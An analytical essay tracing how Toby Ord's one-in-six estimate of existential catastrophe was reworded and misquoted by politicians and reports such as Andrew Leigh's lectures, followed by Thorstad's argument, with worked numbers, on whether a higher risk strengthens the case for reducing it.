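In *The Precipice*, Ord compared his one-in-six estimate to Russian roulette, and warned in the caption to his table that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. He repeated the comparison in a 2021 Guardian article.

Ord was more careful in written evidence to a House of Lords committee examining how Britain plans for extreme risks. The summary of *Three lines of defence* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at "very roughly" one in six. Further on, he writes "I estimate", and a note above the full table calls the numbers "rough personal estimates" and says other experts will differ.

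Ord then turned the evidence into a working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021). He changed "very roughly" to "roughly" and dropped the note about other experts, though "Rough estimates" remains in a caption. He also changed "I estimate" to "I calculate", which is the most misleading of the three changes because the only calculation was to combine his own estimates.

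*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives Ord's estimate as "one in six", without "roughly", but it defines existential risk correctly and attributes the number to him. Rees endorsed the report in its opening pages, but he praised its research agenda and didn't mention the number.

The following year Ord signed a short briefing from Rees's Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with Mercer and the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The briefing, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, puts the likelihood at "as high as one in six". Taken literally, this makes one in six an upper limit, whereas Ord meant it as a best guess that could well be too low.

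The caveats shrank because each of these documents is shorter than a book, and a minister's adviser may read only the summary. Even so, there was room for the phrase "rough personal estimate". All four documents kept the term "existential catastrophe", so it was other people who changed it to "extinction".

### What the politicians cited

Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in September 2021 but did not mention Ord's one-in-six estimate or *The Precipice*. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021), Johnson said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has been around for about 200,000. If the million years were a human life of 80 years, he said, we would now be 16. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

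The number wouldn't have suited Johnson's speech anyway, because he wanted countries to promise deeper emissions cuts before the Glasgow climate summit, and Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at only 1 in 1,000.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economist, has repeatedly used Ord's estimate. He introduced his book on existential risk and populism in the Lowy Institute essay *What’s the worst that could happen?*, where he describes the estimate as the chance of a "species-ending event". He adds that if humanity keeps playing Russian roulette once a century for another millennium, there is a five in six chance that it never reaches the year 3000.

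Leigh correctly calculates a five in six chance of catastrophe within a thousand years if the risk stays constant, but that result contradicts Ord's estimate that humanity has an even chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole future.

Reviewers of Leigh's book repeated its mistake of presenting Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe as an estimate of extinction. The Independent Institute wrote that Ord estimates "the odds of human extinction" at one in six. Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, made the same mistake in 2022, though he also called the judgments behind the figure "knowledgeable guesstimates" and wanted a better explanation of the arithmetic.

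The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* turns the figure into an individual's chance of dying, and concludes that a typical Australian is fifteen times more likely to die in an existential catastrophe than in a car crash. The comparison assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. It also does not account for the many Australians alive today who will die of other causes before most of the century has passed.

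According to Stern, Leigh brought up the one in six again in a speech in Melbourne in 2023. In May 2026, when he was an assistant minister, he gave a lecture in Tasmania that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In it he defines extinction as the complete loss of our species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act". In the next sentence he says that Ord puts the odds of "such a catastrophe" at 1 in 6. Leigh later says that a disaster from which nobody could recover might belong in the same category, but he has already applied the figure to extinction as he defined it.

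Leigh thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts, but this doesn't show that Ord approved that sentence. Leigh also cites Ord's 2024 talk as a source for the odds, although Ord deliberately gave no new total in it. He says that surveys of experts have produced similar figures. The informal 2008 poll did, but the median estimates of extinction risk in the much larger 2022 tournament were far lower.

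AAP, the national news agency, carried both of Leigh's sentences in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. In July, a Canberra Times columnist discussed the lecture's economics at length in *Weakness of economics of extinction* but left out the number.

### The changes and their effects

| Change | Original | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe becomes extinction | Ord: "existential catastrophe" | Leigh in 2026: "complete loss of our species" |
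| A caveat disappears | Ord to the Lords: "very roughly" | *Future Proof*: "at one in six" |
| A limit becomes a best guess | Rees: "no better than" even odds | The Economist: "around 50%" |
| The period changes | Ord: the next 100 years | Leigh for the Lowy Institute: until the year 3000 |

These changes can also make a figure less alarming. When the Economist replaced "no better than" with "around", it made Rees sound slightly more hopeful than he was, though in the same sentence it exaggerated what he was predicting.

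Bostrom's 25% is easy to misquote in all four ways. Effective Altruism Concepts changed his existential disaster to human extinction, but it kept "above 25%" and didn't add a date. It is hard to leave the date out, since nobody can compare the figure with the others without one. Someone who replaced the error message in Aird's database with 25% would wrongly attribute to Bostrom a prediction of a one in four chance of disaster within a hundred years.

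An analogy can change the period a risk estimate covers without readers noticing. The Adam Smith Institute's *Why Existential Risks are really really bad* correctly gives Ord's figure as a risk for the century, then asks whether you would drive if you had a 1-in-6 chance of dying on today's journey. At a constant hazard rate, one in six per century is about 1 in 200,000 per day, so the driver faces more than 30,000 times the daily risk that Ord's estimate implies. The article also says that other academics are "less conservative" than Ord, without mentioning that some, such as MacAskill, have given far lower estimates.

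### Why one person's number travels well

Leigh's 2026 lecture contains a small example of how a named person's estimate gets more attention than a group's. He gives Ord's name, nationality and estimate, then mentions the surveys in the next sentence without giving any numbers or saying who ran them.

Personal estimates probably spread more easily than group results in part because they are quicker to explain. "Toby Ord says one in six" seems to need no explanation, but to report the 2022 tournament fairly, a speaker has to give at least two medians, explain what a superforecaster is, and mention that the experts' estimates differed by a factor of about fifty.

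Unlike a median, a personal estimate also comes with a person's reputation and biography. The publisher's description of Rees's book calls him the Astronomer Royal and the leading British cosmologist of his generation, and concludes that we would do well to take notice. But cosmologists have no special knowledge of bioterrorism or politics, and Rees said in the 2014 lecture that he was straying far from his expertise and speaking as a "citizen scientist". A speaker can also choose which part of a person's biography to mention, including a nationality shared with the audience. Ord was an "Oxford philosopher" in Leigh's essay for the Lowy Institute and an "Australian philosopher" in Tasmania.

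Authors also keep promoting their numbers, which survey participants usually don't do. Ord gave interviews, wrote for newspapers, submitted evidence and signed briefings. Rees was still answering questions about his odds fifteen years after he published them.

Odds of one in two and one in six are easy to picture, as a coin toss and a revolver with one bullet. The 2008 poll's 19% is close to Ord's total but doesn't bring an image to mind. Stern suggests that "1 in 6" has the right psychological impact for a public argument, because people might ignore 1 in 100 and might panic at 1 in 3 or dismiss it as raving. If he is right, Ord's estimate for business as usual, about one in three, would have been a less effective headline figure.

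### What the figures achieved

To show that one of these numbers influenced policy, we would want evidence that an official gave it as a reason for a decision, or that a decision would have been different without it. Most public uses of the numbers are only citations. The better evidence of influence concerns Ord's words and proposals rather than his numbers.

Johnson's speech is the clearest case, since he quoted Ord by name. *Future Proof* mentions that Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office, which may be how the phrase reached him. But Johnson borrowed only Ord's way of describing humanity's immaturity, and he used it to argue for climate targets.

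In his evidence to the House of Lords committee, Ord proposed that government departments manage the risks in their own areas, that a central office under one senior official hold them to account, and that an independent institute audit the whole system. He first called the senior official a Deputy National Security Adviser, then a Chief Risk Officer in the working paper. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the committee went on to recommend an Office for Preparedness and Resilience and a Government Chief Risk Officer.

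Ord appears to have influenced the committee, but it could have found the idea of a chief risk officer elsewhere, since many private companies already have one, as he pointed out. Rees, who helped to write the committee's report, had also been worrying about extreme risks for about twenty years, independently of Ord's table.

The Cambridge briefing lists other signs of progress. Penny Mordaunt, then a minister, said the government needed to follow the work of Ord's institute in Oxford. The first National AI Strategy said the government took the long-term risk from unaligned AI seriously. The briefing doesn't quote either of them citing Ord's estimate of one in six. The government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", though Ord had told the Lords that these risks "are not low in their probability". Officials seem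 to have accepted that extreme risks matter without accepting his estimate.

The government did not accept every recommendation in the briefing. The briefing asked it to assess risks well beyond the next two years, but in January 2023 Rees was still complaining to the Lords that the risk register gave probabilities only for the next two.

Ord's one-in-six estimate may have persuaded people to read his proposal, but the plan would have been worth its price at a much lower risk. It would have cost £8.26 million a year, so if a government pays up to £2 million to save a life, the plan has to save about four lives a year. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is only 1% per century, as low as MacAskill's estimate, that is an average of 7,000 deaths a year for a country of 70 million people. The plan would then pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one part in 1,700.

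Leigh is probably the best example of a politician whose interests changed. He writes that existential risk wasn't a major concern for him when he entered parliament in 2010, but that he now sees it as vital. The Independent Institute reports that his book begins with Ord, but Leigh doesn't say that Ord's estimate changed his mind. In his 2026 lecture, he explicitly avoids advocating any single policy. The lecture's economic argument comes mainly from the economist Charles Jones, whose model can justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI even if it gives no weight to future generations. In the Australian Treasury text, Leigh says that "even a modest probability of catastrophe" is enough for this kind of result.

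### Whether a high figure strengthens the case

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a higher existential risk can give us less reason to act. People who quote one in six usually assume the opposite. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because humanity's future could be so long. If the risk is high in every century, he points out, the future probably won't be long.

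Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, every century has the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends everything. Adding up the chances of getting through one century, two centuries and so on gives the number of centuries that humanity can expect to complete:

expected future = (1 − *r*) / *r* centuries

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would survive an average of five full centuries before an existential catastrophe. Ord's average is six because he also counts the century in which the catastrophe happens. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the average would be 999 full centuries.

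Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by a tenth and has no effect on later centuries. If the risk is one in six, the project has a 1 in 60 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Preventing it would save this century plus an average of five more, so the project is worth 6/60, or a tenth, of a century. If the risk is one in 600, the chance falls to 1 in 6,000, but success would save an average of 600 centuries, so the project is still worth a tenth of a century. A higher risk makes the project more likely to prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future it protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

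It may be unfair to compare equal proportional cuts, since halving a large risk could be harder than halving a small one. But comparing equal absolute cuts makes a high risk look even worse for Thorstad's opponents. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

Thorstad also considers a future that gets better over time, in which the second century from now is twice as valuable as this one, the third three times as valuable, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 50 present centuries if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries at the higher risk and almost 50,000 at the lower. So the better the future could be, the more a high risk reduces the value of protecting it. Even a project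 that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at 20%.

In an essay for the Lowy Institute, Leigh extends Ord's one in six to later centuries at a constant rate, then says that the Earth has room for another 30 million generations over the next billion years. At one in six per century, humanity's chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about 1 in 80 million, so Leigh can't consistently use both the constant risk to frighten his readers and the billion years to inspire them.

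The reply is that the danger is temporary. Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and Ord, Rees and others think the risk could fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The next table uses Thorstad's formula and Ord's estimate of one in six to show how many centuries' worth of value we gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
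|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.4 | 14 | 139 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8 | 80 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 3 | 32 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The project is extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterwards, it makes sense to put significant resources into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

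Ord's estimates imply a short dangerous period. If humanity has a five in six chance of getting through this century and an even chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, its chance of lasting success if it survives this century is 60%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then raises the overall chance of lasting success from 50% to 51%. For a future that could last a billion years, that extra percentage point equals about 100,000 centuries. Thorstad's argument is therefore no objection to someone who accepts both of Ord's numbers, but only the one in six appears in speeches and headlines.

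Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk. Ord and others think the risk is high because new technology is so powerful, and later technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united and patient. Thorstad questions how much this could help. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people started caring about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. He also doubts that voters would accept a government far more patient than they are.

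Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption is the source of the danger in the model, whereas Ord mostly fears new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but people who worry about existential risk say societies have never done so.

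Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks for us. This may be the most important argument for Ord's estimate, because AI accounts for more than half of the total. Humanity might face most of the danger from AI only once, when it first builds machines more capable than itself. But if the risk from AI disappeared after this century and the other risks stayed the same, about 9% per century would remain. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth less than a fifth of a century. For that cut to have astronomical value, AI would also have to make engineered pandemics and the other dangers very unlikely.

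For people who care mainly about those already alive, as in Jones's calculation, a higher risk of death does strengthen the case. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, lowering the risk by a tenth saves about 130 million lives on average if it starts at one in six, and about 1.3 million if it starts at one in 600. But this argument depends on the probability that people will die, and Ord's one in six includes futures in which they survive. Anyone who uses his figure this way first has to work out how much of it is extinction, and he has never published that share.
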